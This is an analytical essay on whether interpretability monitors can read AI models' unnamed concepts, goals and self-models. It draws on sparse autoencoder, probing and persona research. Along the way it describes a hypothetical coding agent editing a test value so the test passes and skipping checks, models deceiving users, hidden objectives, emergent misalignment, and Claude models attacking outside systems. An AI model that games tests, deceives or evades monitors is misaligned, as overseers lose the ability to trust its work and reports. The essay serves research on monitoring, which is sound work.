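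Real networks store activations with limited precision, so the number of states, $N$, is finite. If a layer has 5,000 activations of 16 bits each, then $N = 2^{80{,}000}$, a number with more than 24,000 digits, and there are $2^N$ properties. People could in principle describe any of them by listing the states that have it. But there are only $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so most properties need a description of about $N$ bits, which is too long for anyone to write down.

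Almost all of these properties are arbitrary sets of states that no trained model uses. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude such sets from $M$. The argument would also apply to a mercury thermometer, whose column can stand at any height in a continuous range, but nobody would conclude that a thermometer represents things beyond human understanding.

The argument also doesn't easily extend to the distinctions that a model uses, because a real network computes them and its weights and code therefore already describe them. For example, specifying a direction in our layer and a threshold takes 5,001 numbers, or about 10 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with $N$ bits. Pierucci and colleagues count "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold $t$" as a description, and by this standard the coordinates of an unnamed direction describe it too. Counting descriptions doesn't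 tell us whether anyone can understand them, which is the question here.

### Searching with human labels

A better reason to take unnamed representations seriously is the bias mentioned earlier, that most studies look for properties people have already specified. Network Dissection, a method for image models, compares parts of the network with a fixed vocabulary of objects, textures and colours. To find a persona vector, which is a direction for a character trait, researchers start by describing the trait in ordinary language. These methods can find only the concepts that researchers specify in advance. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but researchers still commonly judge the results by whether someone can name the features.

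Networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet the published findings look familiar. Pierucci and colleagues compare this with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. The findings may look familiar because of where researchers have looked.

Suppose a team tests 100 human labels on a model and finds good matches for 80. The team could get this result whether people can interpret everything in the model or only 1% of it. The 80 matches are therefore no evidence that $X$ is either small or large, so the argument from search bias leaves our estimate of $X$ roughly what it was before the test.

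We need a reason to think that training produces representations that have no human name. Pierucci and colleagues point to theorems showing that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, whether or not people understand the steps. But these theorems only show what networks could compute, and training on human text pushes models towards human categories.

Networks trained on other kinds of data provide a more useful comparison. The Principal Odor Map is a network that arranges molecules in a learned space of smells, and the same representation predicts neural and behavioural responses in distantly related animals. Researchers built and tested the map even though people have trouble putting smells into words. However, it preserves similarities that people perceive, so it isn't clearly beyond human concepts.

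Agents that train together may be a more likely source of such distinctions. Kottur and colleagues found that these agents can develop codes that work almost perfectly for their task but are barely interpretable to people. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that agents that started out communicating in human language drifted from it once the reward depended only on the task. These results are about messages, and a strange message can stand for a familiar idea. But Ohmer and colleagues found that a shared code can also change how agents represent what they perceive. If Pierucci and colleagues are right about this pressure, unnamed representations should be more common in agents that train with each other than in models that have only learned to predict text, though nobody seems to have tested this.

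### Identifying a representation before interpreting it

A search for unnamed representations can't start from a label, so it has to start from the network. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for an internal structure with three properties:

1. Researchers can find it again in a defined range of contexts.
2. Changing it has reliable effects on the model's computation or behaviour.
3. Attempts to say what it represents give weak or inconsistent answers, although the structure itself is stable.

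Imagine that researchers studying a coding agent find a direction in its activations that becomes active before some edits, including in new projects. Adding the direction makes the agent run fewer checks and write longer summaries of its work, and removing it makes both effects disappear. One researcher calls it "haste", another "the task is nearly over" and a third "nobody will read this", but none of these labels predicts when the direction will be active in new sessions. The direction would then be a candidate for an internal distinction that has no human name.

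Researchers can check the second property by intervening on the direction and measuring some outcome, such as the number of checks. They should compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size, because any large change might disrupt the agent. They should then confirm the effect on new data, since a search through thousands of directions and outcomes will turn up some striking pairs by chance. The outcome can be unfamiliar. In one of the invented examples, it is whether the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a".

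Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designating a representation (specifying which one we mean) from interpreting it (saying what it represents). Researchers can also map a designated representation without interpreting it, for instance by recording which other representations are close to it and which changes to the input don't affect it. This approach seems sound, and much of it would be good practice for familiar concepts too.

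The third property is the weakest, because it depends on how hard people have tried to find a description. The direction in the coding agent might combine "late in the session" with "the tests already pass". Each researcher would then have noticed part of it, and a fourth might later find the full description.

All the unnamed representations that Pierucci and colleagues describe are hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception to a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. "Expectation violation" would describe it only roughly. Another is the midpoint between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They concede that this midpoint is of interest only if the model uses it, since any two vectors have a midpoint. A third, the "Echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a feature of their spelling. Pierucci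 and colleagues say that people could describe the Echoid completely, in which case it belongs in $H$ by their own definition. They also discuss real incidents in which Claude models attacked outside systems while describing their surroundings as a simulation, but they warn readers not to treat the incidents as evidence of an unnamed representation.

### Sparse autoencoders as a census

The share of a sparse autoencoder's features that nobody can interpret is an unreliable estimate of the size of $X$, because it depends heavily on the autoencoder.

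The share of features without a human name depends partly on the size of the autoencoder used to find them. Suppose a network tracks three colours and three shapes, and people have concepts for the colours but not for the shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and half of them would be unnamed. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue and this shape". Every feature would then be partly unnamed, although the network is the same. Training can produce this result because it rewards using few features at a time, and the larger autoencoder can describe a coloured shape with one feature instead of two.

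This example adapts one from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They use "canonical units" to mean a unique and complete list of features that can't be split further. To test for completeness, they inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. A feature added new information if the smaller autoencoder then reconstructed the activations more accurately. If accuracy fell, the feature duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already had. When they doubled the size of an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger one's features (43%) had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure".

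Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the features of a first one, to see whether those features could be split further. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The parts of a feature for the Android operating system included one for Californian cities. On average, only about four parts were active for each original feature, and together they accounted for 55% of the variation in the original features' directions.

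They then gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features. Guessing would give 20%, so 73% is what we would expect if the model recognised about two-thirds of the features and guessed the rest. It may have failed to recognise the rest because they match no human concept, or because some of the descriptions, which were also written by a language model, were poor.

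Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, so a canonical list of features may still be found. They are unsure whether one exists. Without one, the share of features with no clear interpretation depends on the autoencoder as well as the network.

The way an autoencoder is trained also affects which features it finds. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that had learned to produce matched brackets, arithmetic expressions or simple English sentences. Autoencoders that could use only a fixed number of features at a time found readable ones, such as a feature for adjectives, but those trained with a penalty on the total activity of their features consistently found none. Researchers taking a census of the same network's features would therefore have concluded that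 it was partly readable or not readable at all, depending on the method they chose.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

Some of a network's activity doesn't appear in any feature, because autoencoders never rebuild activations perfectly. Gao and colleagues found that this error shrinks as autoencoders grow, but seems to level off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of open models.

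They split it into two parts. Suppose an activation vector is $x = 3a + 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are directions of length one at right angles, and the autoencoder has learned only $a$. The error is then $2b$, and we can calculate it directly from the activations, because it equals $(x \cdot b)\,b$. More generally, they wrote

$$x = \text{SAE}(x) + Bx + e(x)$$

where $\text{SAE}(x)$ is the autoencoder's version, $B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activations, and $e(x)$ is whatever remains. $Bx$ probably includes ordinary features that a larger autoencoder would learn. It made up about half of the error, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders.

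As the autoencoders grew, the remainder, $e(x)$, stayed about the same size in the middle layers, provided the autoencoders used the same number of features at a time. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the remainder alone, the features were harder to interpret than those from the predictable part. But leaving the remainder out made the model's predictions worse in proportion to the remainder's size, so it can't all be noise that doesn't affect the predictions.

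This remainder could contain unnamed representations, or familiar concepts in a form that a short list of directions can't capture. It may also include errors that the autoencoder adds. Engels and colleagues reduced the remainder by using the output of autoencoders from earlier layers, which suggests that the autoencoder causes at least part of it. Their results show that autoencoders miss something the model uses, but they don't show that people lack the concepts for it.

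### Readable features that do nothing

A census could also count too many human concepts, because a feature may match a concept without affecting the network's output. In the arithmetic network that Menon and colleagues trained, one feature became active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression, so it looked like part of a counter. They gave the network unfinished sequences that needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and fixed the feature at its highest value, at zero or at the negative of its highest value. The network produced the required number of expressions every time. Changing the feature for adjectives also had essentially no visible effect on the English sentences.

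Most surveys would count these features as interpretable, but $H$ includes only distinctions that the model uses. The arithmetic network clearly keeps track of how many expressions it needs, since it got the number right. It may do this in a form that nobody has identified, or it may store several copies of the count, so that changing one has no effect.

Menon and colleagues then changed how they trained their autoencoders to favour features with causal effects, and this often produced features that were both readable and effective, so the earlier failure doesn't show that these networks work in ways people can't understand. Because of that failure, though, a long list of readable features is weak evidence that human concepts cover most of what a model uses.

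### When a missing concept distorts the others

Researchers might also detect a missing concept through its effects on the concepts they already have. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects to get further from one pole when getting closer to the other. But diving into the ocean can bring the traveller closer to both at once, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

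To measure this, they compare two human concepts with an unlabelled feature from a sparse autoencoder. Let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity between the two concepts, and let $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ be their similarities to feature $j$. The three are frustrated if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{1j}\,S_{2j})$$

For instance, the two distances might have a similarity of −0.6 to each other, and similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 to depth. The product of the last two is +0.2, which has the opposite sign to −0.6. The score for a pair of concepts is the size of the largest such product, here 0.2. These similarities give more weight to directions that affect a classifier's answer on the task, especially when the classifier is nearly undecided. Ordinary similarity between directions didn't reveal the frustration in the paper's tests.

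One test used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both increase with intensity. Parisini and colleagues trained a model to detect sarcasm using only the positive and negative labels, then trained another that also had the intensity label. The frustration between positive and negative was lower in the second model. They got a similar result with photographs of gulls and terns after adding a label for wing pattern.

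The evidence is weak. Each comparison used ten training runs on overlapping data, and both p-values were 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The missing concepts were also human ones that the researchers had withheld. The method might help people detect that their list is incomplete, but nobody has yet used it to find a concept that people didn't already have.

It would also miss some important cases. Suppose an agent's choice depends equally on a named factor and an unnamed one, and the two are independent. A monitor that uses only the named factor would predict the choice correctly 75% of the time, according to a formula Parisini and colleagues derive for simple linear models. The unnamed factor would cause the errors, but it wouldn't make any named concepts contradict each other, because it is unrelated to them.

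### No name yet, or no possible name

People can sometimes learn a model's unfamiliar concepts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, describes a method for extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to chess experts, including grandmasters. The method locates a concept inside the network, checks that it affects how the network plays, and translates it into a form people can use. Schut calls the region these concepts come from "machine-unique knowledge" and labels it $M - H$. Pierucci and colleagues use almost the same notation for $X$, but Schut treats the region as something people can learn from.

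Chess is a favourable case because the rules are fixed, there is a clear standard for a good move, and grandmasters have spent years learning to see patterns on the board. A feature that links music, contracts and computer programs would have no such experts. A player might also find better moves after learning a concept that is close to AlphaZero's but not the same. A stricter test would have players sort new positions by whether the concept applies, then compare their answers with AlphaZero's activations.

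In 2025, Hewitt and colleagues proposed coining new words for model concepts. A new word would let people refer to a concept without a long description, and they might come to understand it through use, as children do with most words. But if people can use the word to change a model's behaviour and still can't predict when it applies, they have named the concept without understanding it.

These proposals suggest that saying a representation has no human name yet is different from saying it could never have one. Pierucci and colleagues mostly define unnamed representations by the concepts available to people, so if people learn one of AlphaZero's concepts, it moves from $X$ to $H$. They hope people will eventually understand these representations where possible. But they also present their claim as going beyond cases that don't require "a concept that humans are themselves incapable of representing",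 which sounds more like saying that some representations could never have a human name.

The stronger claim seems hard to establish, because if one team fails to teach a concept, another might succeed with better examples. The most plausible version is that the shortest accurate description of a distinction might involve thousands of numbers with no useful summary, so that people could write it down but never keep it in mind. Even then, a rough description might be good enough for most purposes, as "expectation violation" might be for the feature that links promises and cadences.

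Under either claim, a monitor's report has no suitable heading for the concept today, but the two claims imply different next steps. If the concept is teachable, it's worth collecting examples and training the people who read the reports. If it isn't, the monitor could still report that a certain direction is active and that adding it in earlier tests made the agent skip checks. A reader could act on that warning without knowing what the direction represents.

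## Goals as a category

"Goal" is probably the heading that people most want on a monitor's report, but they use the word for at least five different things:

- Training reward: the score that developers gave the model's outputs during training, such as one point for every session that ended with all tests passing.
- Instruction: the request in the prompt, here to make a failing test pass.
- Utility function: a set of numbers that an observer fits to the agent's choices, with higher numbers for the options it tends to pick.
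- Represented target: a pattern in the activations that stands for an outcome and guides the agent's steps towards it.
- Standing disposition: a lasting tendency of the character that training gave the model, such as care about doing honest work.

All five could differ in the session where the coding agent changed 31 to 30. The reward favoured passing tests, and the instruction mentioned only the test, though the user presumably cared about the function. The agent's choices over many sessions might fit a utility function that favours short edits. Just before the edit, the represented target might have been as narrow as "this line contains 30". Training might have given the agent the character of a careful programmer, and this session might have been a lapse.

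We can also change one of them without changing the others. If the user adds "don't touch the tests", the instruction changes but the reward doesn't, because the reward ended with training. The reward doesn't determine the target. An agent that earned points for passing tests could have learned to aim for correct code, for passing tests or for a log that contains the word "passed". These aims earn the same points as long as the tests are good, but they lead to different behaviour when a test is wrong or easy to edit. Pierucci and colleagues note that alignment researchers already recognise that a model may learn goals that generalise differently from its training objective.

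People can read the instruction in the prompt, look up the reward in the developers' records, and fit a utility function to the agent's observed choices. They could learn something new from reading activations mainly about targets and dispositions, and most of the evidence so far is about targets.

### The same content, wanted or believed

To read an agent's goal, a monitor has to recover both the content (for example, that the test passes) and the agent's attitude toward it (that the agent wants it, and doesn't just believe or suppose it). A list of active concepts isn't enough to recover even the content. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

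Philosophers distinguish wanting from believing by what should change when the mind and the world don't match. The philosopher Iwan Williams gives an example in *Iwan Williams*, an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview about whether language models have intentions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief on finding the fridge empty, while someone who intends to put beer there should go and get some.

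Suppose a probe finds a pattern for "the test passes" in the coding agent. To test what kind of state it is, we could change the log to show a failure. A belief should fade, whereas a goal should stay and the agent should keep working. A fear might also stay, but the agent would avoid edits that could make the test pass. A supposition should affect the agent's conclusions without leading it to edit anything.

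Training a probe to recognise attitudes directly would be much harder, because people can't label a goal by looking at it, as they can a test file. Researchers could take the label from the instruction, but then the probe might learn to detect the instruction rather than the goal. If they take it from what the agent does next, the probe might learn to detect a forecast of that behaviour.

A probe could also detect a real goal that researchers then attribute to the wrong party. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studies communicative intent, which is what the sender of a message is trying to accomplish. Probes could decode this intent several layers before it affected the model's output, and by default the model often didn't act on it. Steering the activations could make the model act on the intent, so the information was still present and usable. Similarly, "wants the function to be correct"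 might be active in the coding agent as an accurate representation of the user, even while the agent edits the test.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Some of the clearest evidence for represented targets comes from a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. In the version studied, the player walks around an eight-by-eight grid and pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) examined this network after it had learned the game from 250 million steps of play. Its designers hadn't given it a model of the game for predicting the results of its moves, so it wasn't obvious that it could plan.

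Bush and colleagues required that a planner form plans, that it evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence its actions. They guessed that the network would store its plans square by square. For each square, one label gave the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another gave the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either label could instead be "never".

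The probes were very simple, with only $32 \times 5 = 160$ weights each, because the network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each layer and a probe chose between five labels (up, down, left, right and never). The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well hardly improved it, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

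When the researchers drew the decoded pushes as arrows, these usually formed connected paths from boxes to marked squares. In one level, the network first planned a short route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it built paths forwards from a box and backwards from a marked square. Because the labels came from the agent's later moves, the probes alone might have found only a forecast of those moves. But the researchers also changed the plan inside the network and found that they could steer the agent this way.

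This result is close to ideal for a monitor, but it shows only that the network represents the means to its goal, and perhaps subgoals such as "this box goes to that square". The final aim, to get every box onto a marked square, is the same in every level, so it could be built into the way the network's weights construct plans without being represented as an outcome. A monitor that searched the activations for the agent's overall goal might then find nothing, even though every plan served that goal.

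### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models also seem to choose some outcomes before they reach them. In 2025, Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how Claude completes rhyming couplets. In one case, which Williams describes in the interview, the prompt was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

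A feature for "rabbit" was already active before Claude began the second line, so Claude did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. The feature made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and also influenced the words before it. Suppressing the feature made "rabbit" an unlikely ending.

This meets a fairly demanding standard for a represented target, since the pattern stands for a later outcome and shapes the intermediate steps. It is also a favourable case, because the outcome is a single word and people already have a name for it. The method adds some uncertainty. Friedman and Duede explain that the researchers trace such features in a simplified replacement for the model, whose easier-to-read components imitate parts of the original. The findings are only as reliable as the imitation is faithful.

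### Probing an agent for its destination

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals in a system more like the coding agent. They gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from activations recorded just before the model began to reason about its move.

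The non-linear probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On 11 by 11 grids they reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for linear probes. They rarely missed the goal square, but they also labelled several of its neighbours as the goal. Even on 15 by 15 grids, their top prediction was less than two squares off on average. The model therefore seems to encode a rough map of the grid that includes the goal's approximate location.

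Reasoning made this map harder to read. Overall accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards. The next move became easier to read, with accuracy rising from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans were easier to read before the reasoning. Using activations from that point, the best probes predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing. A monitor that reads the activations just before the agent acts might therefore learn more about the next step but less about where the agent is going.

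The map may also help to explain mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of direction. The average is weaker evidence than it looks, because on an open grid two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square. A map with the goal in a random place would therefore also make about half of the mistakes look correct. The stronger evidence comes from grids with few walls, where the figure reached 88.4%.

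The larger problem is the lack of causal evidence. The researchers swapped in activations from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's move only when they swapped the activations at every layer at once, either at the tokens that spelled out the grid or at the last token before the move. Swapping a single layer at the positions where the researchers had used probes to decode the map did not change the move. Swapping every layer at the grid tokens is also similar to showing the model another grid.

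Decoding the goal square also does not show that reaching it is the agent's goal. The prompt marks the square, and the probe learned to find that mark. The same probe might have worked just as well if the instruction had been to avoid the square.

Arghal and colleagues added a useless key to some grids. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. They suspect that the instruction conflicted with what the model had learned in training, where keys often mean progress in a game. If they are right, a report that copied the goal from the prompt would leave out the learned association between keys and progress.

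### A goal that someone planted

In normal use, nobody can check whether the goal a monitor reports for a model is correct. Researchers can get around this by training a model to pursue an objective they choose, then asking people who don't know the objective to find it. Marks and colleagues audited a model with a hidden objective this way in 2025.

Such an audit comes closest to checking claims about a model's goals against a known answer. But auditors might find the objective without reading it from the network, by working it out from the training data or by questioning the model until its answers reveal it. To test a monitor, they would need to find the objective from activations alone. The test should also include similar models without a hidden objective, so that it measures false alarms.

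Even then, the answer key records what the researchers trained for, and the model might instead have learned a collection of habits that produce the right behaviour without a represented target. The researchers also had to describe the objective to train for it, so audits like this mostly test whether people can find goals they already have words for. A goal that a model picked up by accident from an imperfect reward might be much harder to describe.

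### Utility functions that fit too easily

Another approach is to infer what a model wants from what it chooses. One common method gives each outcome a number $U$ and assumes that the chance of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(A) - U(B))}}$$

Arghal and colleagues also built grids with two equally short paths, one with a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If we treat the other runs as choices of the path without a key, the formula gives the key path an advantage of $\ln(0.673/0.327) \approx 0.72$.

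Fitting utilities to a model's choices is informative only when a few numbers predict many choices. With 100 outcomes, for example, 100 numbers have to account for the choices in 4,950 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models' preferences are coherent enough to describe with utilities. This is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because the utilities are a much shorter description than a list of the choices.

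A utility function can summarise an agent's behaviour without being stored inside the agent, just as a coin's bias summarises how it lands without being stored in the coin. For example, if an agent always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, its choices are coherent, and a utility function that falls from A to Z predicts all of them. But the agent only compares letters, and nothing in it needs to assign a value to an option.

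We also can't tell from the fitted utilities whether an agent wants an outcome or fears it. The formula uses only the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility changes none of its predictions. An agent that prefers one failing test to five gets a higher utility for "one failing test", although it may want neither. Chalmers makes the related point that degrees of desire have no obvious absolute scale.

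Choices also depend on beliefs. The coding agent might have changed 31 to 30 because it favours easy edits or because it mistakenly thought the test was wrong. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and co-authors that there are strict limits on what we can learn about an agent's goals from its behaviour when its model of the world is inaccurate. An observer can identify a goal from behaviour under strong assumptions, including that the agent always does what is best for its goal and that the observer can design new situations for it. Arghal and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold for agents built on language models.

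To test whether a model represents utilities, researchers could look for an internal pattern that encodes the value of one outcome, then alter the pattern to raise that value. If the model uses such values, it should choose that outcome more often over each of the other 99, and its choices between the others should not change. If only a few of the 99 comparisons changed, the utility function would probably be an observer's summary of the model's choices rather than something the model uses.

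### Desires and intentions

People also use the word "goal" for both desires and intentions, which are different. Someone can want both to eat a chocolate cake and to lose weight, and an intention settles which of these desires she will act on.

Friedman and Duede list several conditions that philosophers have proposed for desire. One account, which they take from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, says that a desire has a content, has effects, and mostly obeys the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as the link between wanting an outcome and acting to bring it about. Cappelen and Dever use a longer list of conditions, and a system needs to meet only enough of them. The list includes taking pleasure in signs that the desired outcome is happening, believing that the outcome is good, and paying attention to information about it. Researchers could check whether the coding agent attends more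 to test results than to other output, but there is no obvious test for whether it takes pleasure in them.

Williams draws on Bratman's work and looks for five characteristics of intentions in two kinds of internal pattern. One is the kind of feature that led Claude towards "rabbit". The other is the function vector, which Todd and colleagues found when they gave language models a few examples of a task. After "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model continues with "down", and a function vector seems to represent the task of finding opposites. If researchers add this vector while the model reads only the word "common", the model answers "rare". Williams and Bayne (2024) think in *Chatting with Bots* that such vectors may play part of the action-guiding role of intentions.

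| Feature of an intention | How far current evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| It directs behaviour towards its content | Supported while the model is writing, less clear while it reads the prompt |
| It can concern the distant future | Supported over about ten tokens |
| It can be abstract | Supported, since one vector covers a whole type of task |
| It plays a part in planning | Fairly well supported by the rhyming case |
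| It involves commitment | Not shown |

A model produces no text while it reads the prompt, so a pattern active then may describe the task without yet directing anything. The pattern's effect on behaviour could also be a side effect if the model has only learned to predict existing text, because training never rewarded it for text of its own. This second doubt is weaker for a coding agent that developers rewarded for completing tasks.

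The evidence for planning is stronger. In the rhyming case, a feature for "rhymes with 'it'" activates several possible endings, much as having a goal suggests ways to reach it. The planned ending "rabbit" then limits which words can come before it. A person's intentions constrain each other in similar ways. For example, intending to have lunch with a friend rules out leaving town that morning.

An intention involves commitment, which means at least settling on one option and not reconsidering it without a good reason. Claude had features for "habit" and "grab it" active alongside "rabbit", and all of them influenced the line. Williams concludes that the features bias the model towards outcomes without committing it to one. On this evidence, they look more like competing desires than an intention.

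Friedman and Duede object that people also keep a Plan B in mind. Someone who intends to drive to a meeting may choose a route that passes a railway station, in case of traffic. The backup affects how she carries out her plan, but she is still committed to driving. This is a good reason not to treat the influence of "habit" as proof that Claude isn't committed to a plan. But it isn't evidence that Claude is committed, because a person with a Plan B has chosen a Plan A, and what looks like a choice in Claude could be the strongest of several tendencies.

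The stability of these patterns would be easier to test in longer tasks than in couplets. Researchers could interrupt the coding agent with an irrelevant question, then with evidence that the test is correct. An intention should persist after the irrelevant question, but the evidence should give the agent a reason to reconsider it. A target that disappeared after any interruption would be too unstable for a monitor to report as the agent's goal for the session.

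### How well "goal" matches

The category "goal" combines an agent's represented target, its disposition and the instruction it has read, which can all differ from one another. More specific categories match represented targets better. "Where this box will go" and "the word this line will end on" can both be decoded, and changing the pattern that represents either one changes the behaviour as expected. The probes for box destinations in Sokoban also worked on new levels. This is strong evidence that some networks represent some targets, but each of these categories applies to only one narrow task.

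The category "what this agent is trying to achieve" has much weaker support. In the grid experiments, probes could partly decode the destination, but changing a single layer where they had decoded it had no effect. The experiments also didn't rule out the rival description "the square marked as the goal", because the agent always had to reach the marked square.

A small change to the design would separate the two. The grid could contain a red square and a blue square, with an instruction saying which to reach and which to avoid. A pattern that represents the agent's destination should indicate the other square when the instruction is reversed, even though the map stays the same. Swapping the pattern between runs with opposite instructions should then send the agent to the other square. If the agent changed course only when researchers replaced the instruction itself, they would still not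 have found a goal that a monitor could read separately from the prompt.

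## Self-model as a category

The second field in the monitor's report describes the coding agent as an assistant with permission to change any file in the project. To check whether the network contains such a self-model, we first have to decide which self it would be a model of. There are at least four candidates:

- The weights, which all conversations with the model share.
- The running conversation, a single computation over a single text.
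- The assistant character, whose side of the dialogue the model writes.
- The deployed agent, which consists of the model, its tools and permissions, its stored notes and the software that connects them.

A report that is true of one can be false of another:

| Report | True of | False of |
|---|---|---|
| "I can delete files" | the deployed agent, if it has a tool for this | the weights, which only yield probabilities for the next token |
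| "I have never seen this code" | the conversation, before the agent opens the file | the weights, if the training text included the code |
| "I changed this function last week" | the deployed agent, according to its log | the conversation, which began today |
| "I would never cheat on a test" | the assistant character, as its developers describe it | the deployed agent, which has just changed 31 to 30 |

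The monitor's entry mixes two of these selves. "Assistant" describes the character, and "permission to change any file" describes the deployed agent. If an administrator makes the test folder read-only halfway through the session, the claim about permission becomes false, but "assistant" is still accurate. A network could represent the character in detail and have no record of the agent's permissions beyond the text of the prompt.

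Tests of self-awareness also cover more than one kind of self. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, divides self-awareness into four functions. "Knowledge boundary" compares a model's predicted performance with its actual performance. "Minimal self" tests whether a model recognises impossible claims about itself, just as a person should know that she can't fly to Mars even if she doesn't know how many bones she has. "Self-recognition" tests whether a model can recognise its own earlier output without remembering it, and "self-image" tests whether its answers about itself stay the same when someone repeats the questions. A model's knowledge depends largely on its weights, whereas a stable self-image could belong entirely to the character, so there is no reason to expect the knowledge-boundary score to predict the self-image score, or the reverse.

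Models also make claims about themselves that fit none of the four. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a blazer and a red tie. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains such cases by saying that the network sometimes writes the assistant as if it were literally a human. If this is right, the claims may reflect quite accurately how the network represents the character. In that case, a monitor that read this self-representation perfectly would still report, falsely, that o3 has a laptop.

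### A character, or something that plays it

The persona selection model builds on the earlier point that tracking what people want and believe helps to predict text. Training on large amounts of text therefore teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training, in which developers reward good answers, then refines one of these, the assistant. Marks and colleagues think the assistant's traits largely explain how the finished system behaves.

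They suggest looking at each training example and asking what sort of character would respond in this way. In the simplest version, training works like Bayes' rule, where $c$ is a kind of character and $y$ is the response:

$$P(c \mid y) \propto P(y \mid c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose the network initially gives a 2% chance that the assistant is malicious and a 98% chance that it is careful, and that a malicious programmer puts a security flaw in half of all programs while a careful programmer does so in 0.1% of them. A single flawed program would raise the chance that the assistant is malicious from 2% to 91%. But if the user had asked for a flawed program, perhaps for a class, both characters might comply equally often, and the chance would stay at 2%.

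These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles two findings that Marks and colleagues discuss. Models trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues still think it is somewhat too strong to say that training only reweights existing characters.

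On one view, the network is itself an agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons. People often picture it as a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues call the opposite extreme the operating system view. On this view, the network is like a simulation engine with no aims, and only the characters it runs have agency.

These views imply different places to look for a self-model. If the character is the only agent, the network's representation of it is the only self-model a monitor needs. That representation should use the same patterns the network uses for people in stories, and most of those patterns should exist before post-training. If an underlying agent plays the assistant, the network should also contain a self-model of that agent. This second self-model should remain when the model isn't writing the assistant's lines and when the assistant's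 personality changes. It might also be much harder to recognise, because it wouldn't be based on anyone in the training text.

One intermediate possibility is that a network deceives users while the character it simulates is honest. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate Alice lying, and a monitor could look for the lie. Or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would then be lying, because Bob really doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the system would still deceive the user. A monitor that examined only the character being simulated would miss this deception.

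### Evidence from personas

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and co-authors found such vectors in 2025 for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector produced the trait. Prompts, examples and further training could all strengthen the same vectors, which suggests that all three work through a shared representation. The evil vector, for instance, broke down into sparse autoencoder features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, all of which also responded to ordinary training text.

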